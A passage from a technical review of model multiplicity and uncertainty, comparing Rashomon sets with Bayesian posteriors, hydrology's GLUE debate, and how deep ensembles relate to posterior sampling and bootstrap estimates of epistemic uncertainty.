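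*Robustly Estimating Heterogeneity in Factorial Data Using Rashomon Partitions* (Venkateswaran, Sankar and colleagues, 2024) combines the two traditions. Its models, called partitions, specify which combinations of treatments have the same expected outcome. With two doses each of amoxicillin and ibuprofen, for example, one partition groups the four combinations by ibuprofen dose, meaning the amoxicillin dose makes no difference. A Rashomon Partition Set contains every allowed partition whose posterior probability is at least 1 − τ times that of the best one, for a chosen τ between 0 and 1. The method lists all of these partitions because a sample of them could miss a well-supported one with a very different explanation.

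How much the excluded models matter depends on their total probability. Let s be the share of posterior probability inside the set, and let F be the posterior distribution function of some quantity, such as a treatment effect. Then F = s·F_in + (1 − s)·F_out, where F_in and F_out are the distributions for the models inside and outside, so

F_in − F = (1 − s)(F_in − F_out).

Averaging only over the set therefore gives an error of at most 1 − s in any cumulative probability. Venkateswaran and colleagues prove a looser bound that does not require s. If each of K models in the set has a posterior probability of at least θ, then s is at least Kθ, and for θ above a certain level the error is at most 2(1 − Kθ). However, they note that θ is hard to calculate because calculating it requires listing the full space of models.

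### What a tolerance means in odds

Since a cut on relative likelihood amounts to a tolerance on the average log loss L, a tolerance also implies odds. For models with fixed coefficients and equal priors, if m̂ is the best-fitting model and n the number of training examples, then

p(m | data) / p(m̂ | data) = exp(−n[L(m) − L(m̂)]).

A model at the edge of the Rashomon set, with a loss ε above the best, is therefore exp(−nε) times as probable as the best model. With a tolerance of 0.01, this ratio is 0.37 for 100 examples and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for 10,000. So the models this tolerance admits are serious competitors in a small study, but some are individually almost impossible in a large one.

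The tolerance has to shrink in proportion to 1/n to keep the odds at the edge constant. Occam's window with C = 20 corresponds to ε = ln(20)/n, or about 3.00/n. By Wilks' theorem, ε for a 95% likelihood region is half the chi-squared threshold divided by n. The threshold is 3.84 for one parameter, which gives ε = 1.92/n, and 18.3 for ten parameters, which gives ε = 9.15/n.

| Examples | Relative likelihood at the edge if ε = 0.01 | ε for Occam's window, C = 20 | ε for a 95% region, one parameter | ε for a 95% region, ten parameters |
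|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.030 | 0.019 | 0.092 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 | 0.0019 | 0.0092 |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.00030 | 0.00019 | 0.00092 |

A fixed tolerance of 0.01 thus matches Occam's window at about 300 examples. It is stricter than the window with fewer examples and looser with more.

These odds compare one model with another, but improbable models can matter if there are enough of them. With 10,000 examples, it takes about 3 × 10⁴³ models at the edge to equal the best model's posterior probability. No list of trees is that long, but in a class with many adjustable coefficients, the number of models at a given loss grows very quickly as the loss rises above the minimum.

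In the standard large-sample approximation with d coefficients and a nearly flat prior, 2n times the excess loss of a model drawn from the posterior follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. The average excess loss is therefore d/(2n). For 1,000 coefficients and 20,000 examples, this is 0.025, with a standard deviation of about 0.001, so a tolerance of 0.01 above the best fit's loss would exclude nearly the whole posterior. A fixed tolerance can thus be far too narrow for a flexible model class even when it is far too wide for a simple one.

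For a finite class, one can also work out how small a tolerance is safe if one of the M models is true. Take any rival. Averaged over the datasets that the true model could produce, the ratio of the rival's likelihood to the true model's is at most 1, because multiplying the ratio by the true model's probabilities leaves the rival's probabilities, which sum to 1. The ratio therefore exceeds C with a probability of at most 1/C, and the probability that any rival's ratio exceeds C is less than M/C. Setting M/C = 0.05 gives

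ε = ln(M/0.05)/n.

With 10,000 models and 5,000 examples, the tolerance is about 0.0024. The coverage proof for label errors needed 0.072 for the same numbers, although the two losses have different scales. The smaller tolerance requires a much stronger assumption, that one of the models gives the correct probability for every case. Under the formula, C = 20 guarantees nothing if there are more than a few models, although the true model may do much better than the guarantee.

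In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) set the tolerance with a significance test. They trained 50 networks for each of 20 combinations of medical dataset and network design, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. They used Clopper–Pearson intervals, exact confidence intervals for proportions, to find the smallest drop from the best network's accuracy that would be statistically significant at the 5% level. All but two of the 1,000 networks fell within that margin.

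This tolerance also narrows with more data, but as 1/√n instead of 1/n. For an accuracy of 90%, the usual approximation gives a 95% margin of about 5.9 percentage points with 100 test cases and 0.6 points with 10,000. With a comparable tolerance on log loss, the odds at the edge would therefore still fall toward zero as data accumulate. Failing to find a difference is also weak evidence that models are equally good. On one set of breast ultrasound images, accuracy varied by up to 16% between networks that the test could not distinguish.

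The right tolerance also depends on its purpose. For approximating the full posterior, Venkateswaran and colleagues recommend the largest set the analyst can compute, because every added model improves the approximation. For scientific interpretation they recommend a small set, because models that the data barely support would dilute the results. Both recommendations assume that the analyst weights the models by their posterior probability or reads them as separate explanations. With equal weights, a larger set doesn't bring the average closer to the posterior.

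### Counting models

Weighting good models equally still requires a prior, because the share of them that predict default is undefined until someone decides how to count them. Suppose a lender refuses applicants with a risk above 30%, and the good models form a continuous family whose predictions for one applicant run from 10% to 50%. If the lender counts models evenly by predicted probability, half of them lead to a refusal. If the lender counts the same models evenly by log-odds, the scale on which logistic regression works, only 39% do.

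Lists of discrete models have a similar problem. Venkateswaran and colleagues point out that different decision trees can represent the same statistical model. A tree that splits first on ibuprofen and then on amoxicillin can sort patients into the same four groups as a tree that splits in the opposite order. The number of duplicates grows with the tree's complexity, so counting each tree once favors complex models. Duplicates don't affect the lowest and highest predictions, so the viable prediction range avoids this problem.

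Counting models evenly also favors those that fit worse. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* for the largest possible Rashomon set, which contains every way of labeling N cases whose expected accuracy is within ε of the best achievable. As N grows, the average accuracy of these labelings converges to the best accuracy minus ε, the lowest the set allows. This is because vastly more labelings have accuracy near that limit than halfway between it and the best.

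For linear models, the Rashomon set under squared loss is an ellipsoid around the best coefficients. With d coefficients, models with less than half the permitted excess loss, ε, fill 2^(−d/2) of its volume, which is 0.1% for 20 coefficients. A 20-coefficient model drawn uniformly from the ellipsoid has an average excess loss of 91% of ε, or 0.0091 if ε is 0.01, regardless of the number of examples. For a comparable problem with 10,000 examples, a model drawn from the posterior would have an average excess loss of 0.001. Predictions from the uniformly drawn models would have about three times the standard deviation of predictions from the posterior draws.

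Dai and colleagues also derived how often a random member of their set changes the label of a particular case. Let p be the true probability of a "yes" for that case. As N grows, the share of labelings that differ from the best possible label converges to

1 / (1 + exp(C·|2p − 1|)),

where C is a constant that depends on the tolerance and on how the true probabilities vary across cases (it is unrelated to the cutoff in Occam's window). If they are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the tolerance is two percentage points, C is about 6.4. Half the labelings then change the label of a case with p = 0.5, 22% change it for p = 0.6, and 0.6% change it for p = 0.9.

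This result counts against treating the share of dissenting models as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Dai and colleagues define the set using the true probabilities, so their theory involves no ignorance about f*(x). The labelings still disagree, most of all where the outcome is closest to a coin toss. Their disagreement measures aleatoric uncertainty and the size of the tolerance. The set includes labelings that no ordinary training method would produce, and it uses accuracy instead of log loss, so the formula need not hold for a set of logistic regressions. But the result shows that models in a large Rashomon set can disagree even when nothing relevant is unknown.

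Hsu and Calmon use worst-case weights instead of equal ones. These weights can change from one applicant to the next, so they cannot be anyone's probabilities for the models.

Using a posterior also requires choosing how to count models, because the prior weights them before the data arrive. Venkateswaran and colleagues make all allowed partitions with the same number of groups equally probable, and favor partitions with fewer groups. They prove that, for a given number of groups, this prior minimizes the largest possible difference between its posterior and that of any other prior. An analyst with no reason to prefer another prior can defend this one on that ground. Choosing a prior has an advantage over counting models equally after seeing the data, because the likelihood then corrects the prior, and in a small model class the prior matters less as data accumulate.

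### Correcting for the models outside the set

If the posterior is the right target, a Rashomon set can still help to compute it. Fan, Pan and McCormick (2026), in *Rashomon-Seeded Annealing for Robust Bayesian Inference in Factorial Designs*, argue that averaging over the set alone understates uncertainty because it treats all the excluded models as impossible. Their method uses a Rashomon Partition Set as a starting point for exploring the whole space:

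1. It draws a first model from a mixture of three sources: the set itself, in proportion to posterior probability; the models one small change away from the set; and the whole model space, with equal probability for every model.
2. It then moves the model through a series of intermediate distributions that lead gradually from the starting mixture to the posterior. At each stage it proposes small changes to the model and accepts or rejects them at random, with probabilities that favor models the current distribution makes more likely.
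3. It keeps a weight for each run. At each stage, it multiplies the weight by the ratio of the new distribution to the old one at the current model.
4. It repeats this many times and averages the final models with these weights.

The weights correct for the starting mixture, just as p(m | data)/q(m) corrects for a known sampling procedure. Because the mixture gives every model some chance of selection, the weighted average converges to the full Bayesian average from any starting set as the number of runs grows. A good starting set only reduces the number of runs needed.

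Fan and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in two settings, 50 times each. The smaller setting had 12 treatment combinations, few enough to compute the exact posterior. The larger had 36, too many for that, so they compared their results with a conventional random search of about a million steps. In both settings, averages and 95% intervals from the set alone were less accurate than those from the corrected method. The corrected results stayed accurate across the tolerances they tried, even with a small starting set. In the larger setting, the correction took about 180 seconds on average, roughly 70% less time than the conventional search.

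The results on real data were more mixed. The table compares each method with a conventional search. Interval overlap is the length two intervals share divided by the length they cover together, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Dataset | Method | Error in the averages | Interval overlap | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable donations | Set alone | 0.050 | 0.997 | 7 |
| Charitable donations | Corrected | 0.010 | 0.991 | 1,199 |
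| Telomere length | Set alone | 0.734 | 0.901 | 4 |
| Telomere length | Corrected | 0.000 | 0.965 | 2,915 |

In the donation data, the 123 models in the set already gave intervals as good as the corrected ones, so leaving out the other models did not noticeably understate uncertainty. In the data on telomere length, a marker of cellular aging, the set contained 2,435 models, yet averaging over them suggested that telomeres lengthen with age among white participants, the opposite of what one would expect. Fan and colleagues report that this effect was probably an artifact of leaving out the other models. A larger set can thus be a worse substitute for the posterior, because what matters is its share of the probability.

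The correction on the telomere data used 300 runs, but their weights were so unequal that they were equivalent to about 39 equally weighted runs. The reference was a 3,000-step search, not an exact answer. The simulations are therefore better evidence that the method recovers the posterior, but they do not test whether the posterior describes well what the data leave uncertain.

### When no model is true

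The Bayesian case against wide sets depends on one of the models being true, or nearly so. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, explains that model averaging makes predictions on the assumption that exactly one of the models generated all the data. The weights represent only temporary uncertainty about which one it was. As data accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to a single model, even if every model is wrong.

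Minka's example has three overlapping circles. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them, and each of the three models predicts "o" inside its own circle. A majority vote of the models is always right. As Bayesian averaging gets more data, it moves its weight to the one model that happens to fit slightly better, so its accuracy falls. Minka notes that the same shift would eventually happen if the models had error rates of 20% and 19.99%.

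The posterior can also become confident in one of two equally accurate models. Suppose two classifiers each err on 20% of cases, independently, so that they disagree on 32% of cases. Each gives its own label a probability of 80% in every case. These probabilities can't all be correct for either classifier, because if they were, the other classifier would err on 39% of cases instead of 20%. Each extra error divides a classifier's likelihood by four. After 1,000 cases, their error counts typically differ by about 18 through chance, which gives odds of around 70 billion to one. In nearly nine out of ten datasets of this size, the odds favor one of the two by at least 20 to 1.

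The two classifiers are equally accurate, so luck determines which one gets the higher posterior probability. The posterior average still follows that classifier almost entirely, and the mutual information is close to zero even on cases where the two disagree. A Rashomon set with a tolerance of a few percentage points would usually include both and show the disagreement. This is the best argument for wide sets, and it does not require treating bad models as good.

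Bayesian writers acknowledge the problem. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) warns that a posterior probability close to one may mean only that a model "seems less useless than the rest", and recommends also studying the models' limits. According to *Why are there many equally good models?* (2026), describing the full Rashomon set instead of selecting one model allows "more honest uncertainty quantification". This is a fair criticism of selecting a single model and of a posterior that has collapsed onto one wrong model, but it is less convincing against a posterior that still spreads its weight over several models.

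Minka's own solution is to change the model class. If the candidates include every weighted combination of the three circles, Bayesian averaging converges to the majority vote. This works when the analyst can guess what is missing. Otherwise, an alternative is to make the posterior learn more slowly. A generalized posterior replaces the likelihood with a function of the loss, for example

p(m | data) ∝ p(m) · exp(−ηnL(m)),

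where L is the average loss and η controls the speed of learning. If L is the log loss, η = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. With η = 0.01, the odds of 70 billion to one between the two classifiers fall to about 1.3 to one.

Choosing η is difficult. If it is 1/n, a model at the edge of the Rashomon set has exp(−ε) times the weight of the best model at any sample size, or 0.99 times when ε = 0.01. A fixed tolerance on the average loss therefore makes sense for someone who wants a posterior that never sharpens with more data. Venkateswaran and colleagues use a generalized posterior whose loss is the mean squared error, with no factor of n. As written, doubling the data without changing the errors would leave the odds between two partitions unchanged. This protects against overconfidence in a wrong model, but it also prevents the data from settling which of two models is better when one of them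 is right.

### A threshold set by judgment in hydrology

Hydrologists have argued over this trade-off for decades. Models that predict river flow from rainfall have parameters that nobody can measure directly, and very different parameter values often reproduce a river's recorded flow about equally well. In *The Future of Distributed Models* (1992), Keith Beven and Andrew Binley proposed generalized likelihood uncertainty estimation, or GLUE. The modeler draws many sets of parameter values from wide ranges, runs the model with each set, and scores how well it matches the observed flow. The modeler then rejects every set that scores below a chosen threshold, weights the rest by their scores, and takes the range of uncertainty from the weighted predictions. The result is a weighted Rashomon set that depends on the modeler's judgment in choosing both the score and the threshold.

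A common score is the share of the variation in flow that the model explains. If two parameter sets score 0.80 and 0.75, GLUE can give the second 0.94 times the weight of the first, whether the record covers 100 days or 1,000. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the second set's highest achievable likelihood over n days would be (0.20/0.25)^(n/2) times the first's, which is about 0.00001 for 100 days and 3.5 × 10⁻⁴⁹ for 1,000.

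In *Hydrological Forecasting Uncertainty Assessment* (2006), Pietro Mantovan and Ezio Todini argued that GLUE with informal scores is incoherent as Bayesian inference, because it does not learn properly from additional data and so exaggerates uncertainty. If the error model is right, their objection is correct, and the calculation above shows how much information the informal score discards.

Beven, Paul Smith and Jim Freer replied in *So Just Why Would a Modeller Choose to Be Incoherent?* (2008) that a formal likelihood is appropriate only when its assumptions about the errors hold, and that in hydrology they often do not. Rain gauges miss storms, the model simplifies the catchment, and an error on one day tends to continue into the next. If 1,000 days of such errors contain only as much information as 50 independent ones, the likelihood ratio in the example is about 0.004 instead of 3 ×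 10⁻⁴⁹. A likelihood that ignores this dependence would reject good parameter values with great confidence. GLUE also permits a formal likelihood where the modeler can justify one.

This reply explains why a modeler might discount the data, but not by how much. Correlated errors are a reason to count fewer days, while the informal score ignores the length of the record. Beven's later proposal, "limits of acceptability", is more specific. Before running the model, the modeler decides how far its output may depart from each observation, given the errors in measured rainfall and flow, and then rejects parameter sets that exceed those limits. The threshold is still a judgment, but other hydrologists can check it against what they know about the gauges, which they cannot do with a tolerance of 0.01 chosen by convention. If every parameter set fails, the modeler learns that the model is inadequate.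 Neither a posterior nor a tolerance measured from the best model can give that result, because both always keep at least one model.

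## The case that retrained networks sample plausible functions

Many researchers train several networks from different seeds and treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, although nobody knows the probability q(m) that ordinary training produces a given network m. The Bayesian defense is that training finds functions roughly in proportion to their posterior probability, or at least closely enough that the average is correct. A frequentist defense starts instead from how much the predictions would change with a different sample of training data.

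### How a deep ensemble works

The standard recipe comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. For classification, it has four steps:

1. Choose a network design that outputs class probabilities, and a loss that rewards correct probabilities, such as the log loss.
2. Give each of M networks its own random starting weights. The recommended number is five.
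3. Train each network separately on the whole dataset, with the examples in a different random order.
4. Average the predicted probabilities, with equal weights.

An optional extra is to train on slightly distorted copies of the examples as well. For regression, each network m predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². If μ̄ is the average of the means, the variance of the combined prediction is

(1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)².

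The first term is the noise that the networks expect in the outcome, and the second is their disagreement.

Before deep ensembles, a common way to make ensemble members differ was bagging, which trains each member on a sample drawn with replacement from the data. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their networks worse. They therefore trained every network on the same data, so the spread of a standard deep ensemble reflects differences in random seeds but not in training data.

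Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measure disagreement by summing the Kullback–Leibler divergences of M networks' predictions from the average prediction. The sum equals M times the mutual information. Researchers use disagreement to recognize unfamiliar inputs, decide which cases to pass to a person, and choose which examples to label next. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed letters to networks trained on handwritten digits, the networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. But most of the group's tests used the entropy of the averaged prediction, which measures total uncertainty rather than disagreement.

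An ensemble of five networks predicts better than a single network but is too small to measure disagreement precisely. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the error rate was 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten. But if 2% of all retrained networks would give an input a different label, about 90% of five-network ensembles would include none of those networks. And if the predictions are roughly normally distributed, a variance estimated from five networks has a standard error of about 70% of the true variance.

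Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian. Following Minka, they saw an ensemble as a combination of models rather than as Bayesian averaging, and they expected ensembles to do better when the true function is outside the model class.

### Separate runs reach separate functions

The Bayesian interpretation of ensembles came later, to explain why they outperformed methods designed to approximate the posterior. The popular methods start from one trained network and approximate the posterior with a distribution over similar networks. This misses any good networks in other regions, which training from new random weights may find.

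Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested this on image datasets. They generated variants of one trained network by moving its weights in a random direction, by dropout, and by drawing weights from two kinds of normal distribution fitted to the last stretch of training. They then compared these variants with networks trained from new seeds. They compared predictions rather than weights because renumbering the units inside a network changes its weights without changing its function.

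Less accurate networks disagree more because they make more mistakes, so Fort and colleagues divided the share of images on which a network disagreed with the original by that network's error rate. A network that disagrees on 8% of images and is wrong on 10% scores 0.8. At similar accuracy, networks trained from new seeds scored higher than those from any of the four local methods, and the gap was larger for harder datasets and more powerful networks. The local samples' predictions stayed close to those of the original network. Hsu and colleagues likewise found that dropout can miss disagreement that retraining reveals.

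Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, turned this into an argument about Bayesian model averaging. The Bayesian prediction is an integral over all possible weights. If only a few networks can be evaluated, taking one from each of several good regions covers more of the integral than taking them all from the same region, where they would give nearly the same prediction. They add that an accurate average does not require samples from the posterior, or even a faithful approximation to it.

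This is a good defense of the average prediction, but not of the disagreement. Two networks that predict 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as two that both predict 0.5, but much higher mutual information. To get the mutual information right, an ensemble also needs roughly the right share of networks making each prediction. Wilson and Izmailov drop the claim that ensembles sample from the posterior, which is the usual reason to expect those shares to be right.

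*The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) answers the objection that ensembles combine models instead of expressing uncertainty about which model is right. It argues that as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates and the ensemble's different solutions should converge too. Disagreement would then shrink with more data, as epistemic uncertainty should. But this argument only covers the limit of infinite data, and disagreement could approach zero in that limit yet still be far too large or too small at every realistic sample size.

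### Comparisons with long posterior simulations

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) compared ensembles with a much better approximation to the posterior. The researchers used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which explores the possible weights by simulating a particle that slides over a landscape where better-supported weights lie lower. If it runs long enough, it produces samples from the true posterior. For CIFAR-10, they ran three independent simulations on 512 specialized processors and kept 240 networks from each. This took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data.

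The table compares averaged predictions with those of the simulation. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities, so 0 means identical predictions and 1 means no overlap. The first row compares one simulation with the other two, which shows how close a match we can expect from even a very good method. The corrupted images are test photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage.

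| Method | Same top class | Total variation | Same top class, corrupted images | Total variation, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another simulation | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Best faster sampling method | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| Cloud around one network | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |

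On ordinary images, the ensemble closes about two-thirds of the gap in total variation between a single network and another simulation, and it closes somewhat less on corrupted images. As Wilson and Izmailov predicted, the ensemble is closer to the posterior average than a group of networks clustered around a single one, although some sampling methods are closer still.

However, ensembles can be useful for reasons other than resembling the posterior. On corrupted images, the ensemble was right 77.0% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the simulation of the posterior. The ensemble's advantage there must come from some difference between it and the posterior, at least for the prior that Izmailov and colleagues used.

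They also found that the good regions are less separate than the Bayesian defense suggests. A single simulation is very unlikely to jump between isolated regions, yet its samples varied nearly as much as samples pooled from several simulations for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% of those on a dataset of movie reviews. The local methods that Fort and colleagues tested evidently stayed too close to their starting point. Retraining with new seeds takes little compute and produces varied functions, but a sampler that travels further can also find them without restarting.

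Izmailov and colleagues compared averaged predictions, so their agreement scores do not show whether an ensemble's members disagree as much as posterior samples do. Two other observations suggest a difference. The ensemble's averaged predictions were more confident than the simulation's, and for some images the simulation alternated between networks that gave the correct class a probability near 1 and networks that gave it a probability near 0.

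They suggest that this comes from the prior. A prior that allows large weights favors very confident networks, and the data do not correct this because a flexible network can fit them while staying confident. The average prediction can still be well calibrated. But if half the networks predict 0.99 and half predict 0.01, the mutual information is 0.64 nats out of a total of 0.69, so nearly all the uncertainty counts as epistemic, even if the outcome is a coin toss. Matching the posterior's disagreement would therefore be a success only if the prior were credible.

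### How often training finds each function

How well an ensemble's disagreement matches the posterior's depends on how close q is to the posterior. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues measured q on problems small enough to allow it in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train a network, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples.

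In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 handwritten digits to tell odd from even. They treated two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images. This allows 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. The network could in principle express any of them while fitting the training data perfectly. They trained the network a million times from random starting weights and counted how often each function appeared. For comparison, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, which approximates the posterior of a very wide network and is much easier to sample.

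The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The 913 functions in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. Their probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average function has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. The average error rates were also close, at 1.88% for training and 1.61% for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with other training algorithms, network designs and datasets.

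This is the best evidence that retraining behaves like posterior sampling. It is also directly relevant to disagreement. Because the networks' errors on different images were nearly independent, the probability of a whole set of labels depends mainly on how often networks mislabel each image. Both methods must therefore produce networks that tend to mislabel broadly the same images.

But a several-fold difference in a function's probability matters more for measuring disagreement than for finding the likely functions. If 2% of posterior samples and 10% of retrained networks mislabel an image, the probability of a function with only that error differs between the two by a factor of about five. That would count as a good match, but the ensemble's disagreement would greatly overstate the doubt about that image. The experiments also used only two classes, at most 100 test images, and labels instead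 of probabilities, and they compared training with an approximate posterior.

Mingard and colleagues define a function's prior probability as the chance that a network with random weights expresses it. The match therefore means that training finds each function about as often as drawing random weights until a network fits the data would. They found that this prior strongly favors simple functions, which tend to generalize well on these datasets. Someone with no reason to expect a simple function need not accept the resulting posterior.

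### Changes that make the ensemble exact

In some cases it is possible to prove that an ensemble samples from the posterior, but only after changing how it is trained. Take a linear model with one coefficient, y = wx + noise, where the noise has variance σ² and the prior for w is normal with mean 0 and variance s². The posterior variance of w is

V = 1 / (1/s² + Σxᵢ²/σ²).

An ordinary ensemble fails here because the penalized loss has a single minimum. Every seed leads to the same w, so the members never disagree, no matter how little data there is.

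Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer fixed this in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Each member draws its own value w₀ from the prior and adds fresh noise of variance σ² to each outcome, which gives ỹᵢ. It then minimizes

Σ(ỹᵢ − wxᵢ)²/σ² + (w − w₀)²/s².

The solution is w = V(Σxᵢỹᵢ/σ² + w₀/s²). Across members, its mean is the posterior mean and its variance is V²(Σxᵢ²/σ² + 1/s²), which equals V, the posterior variance. So each member is an exact draw from the posterior. The same proof works for linear models with any number of coefficients if the prior and the noise are normal.

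Both sources of randomness are necessary. Without the noise in the outcomes, the variance across the members is only V²/s², which is a tenth of the correct variance if the data have reduced the variance of w to a tenth of its prior value.

For neural networks, Osband and colleagues build each member by adding the outputs of two networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained on the data. Near the training examples, the trained network learns to cancel the random network's output. Far from them, the data don't constrain the sum, so the members disagree. The proof does not cover neural networks, and the size of the disagreement depends on the scale the analyst chooses for the random networks. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes a related method, anchored ensembling, which pulls each member's weights toward a separate draw from the prior and also approximates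 the posterior.

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, make the members interact during training. In an ordinary ensemble, each member climbs toward a peak of the posterior, so even an infinite number of members would sit only on the peaks. D'Angelo and Fortuin add a force that pushes similar members apart. Let k(wᵢ, wⱼ) be a similarity that falls as the weights of members i and j move apart. At each step, wᵢ moves in the direction

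∇ log p(wᵢ | data) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to wᵢ. The first term pulls the member toward better-supported weights. The second estimates how crowded its neighborhood is and pushes it toward emptier space. The two balance when the density of members matches the posterior. D'Angelo and Fortuin show that the ensemble converges to the posterior as the number of members goes to infinity, where the estimate of crowding becomes exact.

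This guarantee is of limited help with five or ten networks, which are too few to fill a space with millions of dimensions. Networks with different weights can also compute the same function, so pushing the weights apart may not make the predictions differ. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also tried a force that pushes the networks' predictions apart. On a small regression problem, the spread of predictions from these ensembles came closer to that of a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulation. Ordinary ensembles and those with a force between weights showed too little uncertainty, especially in the gap between clusters of data.

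### The frequentist defense

Jain and Bates, in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, defend ensembles without treating each network as a posterior sample. They start with what mutual information measures in a large sample. Let n be the number of training examples, pₖ the true probability of class k for an input, and σₖ²/n the large-sample variance of the model's estimate of pₖ. They prove that

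mutual information ≈ (1/2n) Σₖ σₖ²/pₖ.

With two classes, the mutual information is approximately the variance of the predicted probability divided by 2p(1 − p). A standard deviation of five percentage points gives 0.005 nats if the true probability is 50%, and 0.014 if it is 90%, so the same spread gives higher mutual information when the outcome is more predictable. For a coin tossed n times, the variance of the estimated probability of heads is p(1 − p)/n, so the mutual information is about 1/(2n) whatever the coin's bias.

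The formula makes it possible to estimate a Bayesian quantity by refitting the model to altered data. This technique is called the bootstrap:

1. Give every training example a random weight, drawn so that the weights average one.
2. Fit the model to the weighted data.
3. Repeat this many times, then compute the mutual information from the predictions.

In large samples, the refitted parameters have the same normal distribution around the best fit as posterior samples. Jain and Bates prove that the ratio of the true mutual information to the bootstrap estimate therefore approaches 1. In a logistic regression simulation, 100 refits gave almost the same epistemic uncertainty as 100 posterior samples.

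### Seed variation and data variation

Refitting a neural network changes both the seed and the data weights, and the bootstrap estimate can be split into a part for each. If we average the predictions over seeds for each reweighted dataset, the data part is the mutual information between these averages. The seed part is the mutual information between seeds within a dataset, averaged over datasets. The two parts sum to the full estimate.

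Suppose that networks trained on one reweighted dataset predict 0.9 or 0.5, depending on the seed, and networks trained on another predict 0.5 or 0.1. The averages are 0.7 and 0.3, so the data part is 0.082 nats. The seed part is 0.102 nats, and the total is 0.184. A deep ensemble estimates only the seed part, using the original data instead of a reweighted dataset.

Jain and Bates measured the two parts on four datasets. They trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on a low-resolution version of ImageNet. For ISIC, a set of skin lesion images, they trained a small network on features from an existing image model, and for AG News, a set of news articles, they adjusted an existing language model. They used 25 reweighted versions of each dataset with 25 seeds each, except for ImageNet, where they used ten versions with ten seeds each.

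| Dataset | Training examples | Data part relative to seed part | Ensemble estimate relative to seed part | Rank correlation of ensemble estimate and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| ISIC | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| AG News | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

Each ratio is the slope of a line fitted across test inputs. The seed part is larger on every dataset, and the ensemble's estimate is close to it in size and ranking. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles succeed because they capture most of an estimate that is provably correct in large samples.

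The seed part remains much larger than the data part when the setup changes. With the more common bootstrap, which leaves out some examples, the data part on CIFAR-10 rises to 0.24 of the seed part. With only 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, it is 0.21. If anything, the table's figures for the data part are too high. An average over 25 seeds still varies somewhat with the choice of seeds, so the averages for two datasets would differ a little even if the data made no difference. If Jain and Bates used fresh seeds for each dataset, this alone would produce a ratio of about 0.04, or 0.10 for ImageNet. They also note that Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) got a similar result for regression.

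The size of the seed part depends on how much of the model the analyst retrains. CIFAR-10 cut to 2,500 images still has a much lower ratio than ISIC with 900, so the amount of data probably doesn't fully explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that all the ISIC networks share the same features and differ only in a small final network, so the seed has less effect. Likewise, an ensemble made by fine-tuning one existing language model with several seeds does not show how the predictions would differ if the language model itself were retrained.

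### What the theorem covers

The theorem assumes that the model class is well-specified, that its parameters are identifiable (different parameter values give different models), and that each fit comes very close to the unique best one. Under these assumptions, every seed leads to essentially the same model for a given set of weights, as in the one-coefficient example. The seed part is therefore negligible, and the bootstrap estimate consists almost entirely of the data part.

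The theorem's guarantee therefore applies to the data part, which the experiments find to be the smaller one. If the theorem's assumptions held for these networks, the seed part would be close to zero, and an ordinary ensemble would miss nearly all the epistemic uncertainty. The seed part is large, so the assumptions fail, and the theorem gives no reason to think that the full estimate equals the Bayesian mutual information. Jain and Bates acknowledge that identifiability and correct specification are doubtful for neural networks, but the problem is worse than a loose approximation, because they justify ensembles by the seed part, which would be close to zero if the assumptions held.

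The seed part may represent the posterior's spread across separate regions of good fit, which a theorem about a single best fit cannot describe. This interpretation relies on the Bayesian defense, which requires training to reach each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. The evidence for that comes from small problems such as those Mingard and colleagues studied, and the frequentist argument adds no further support.

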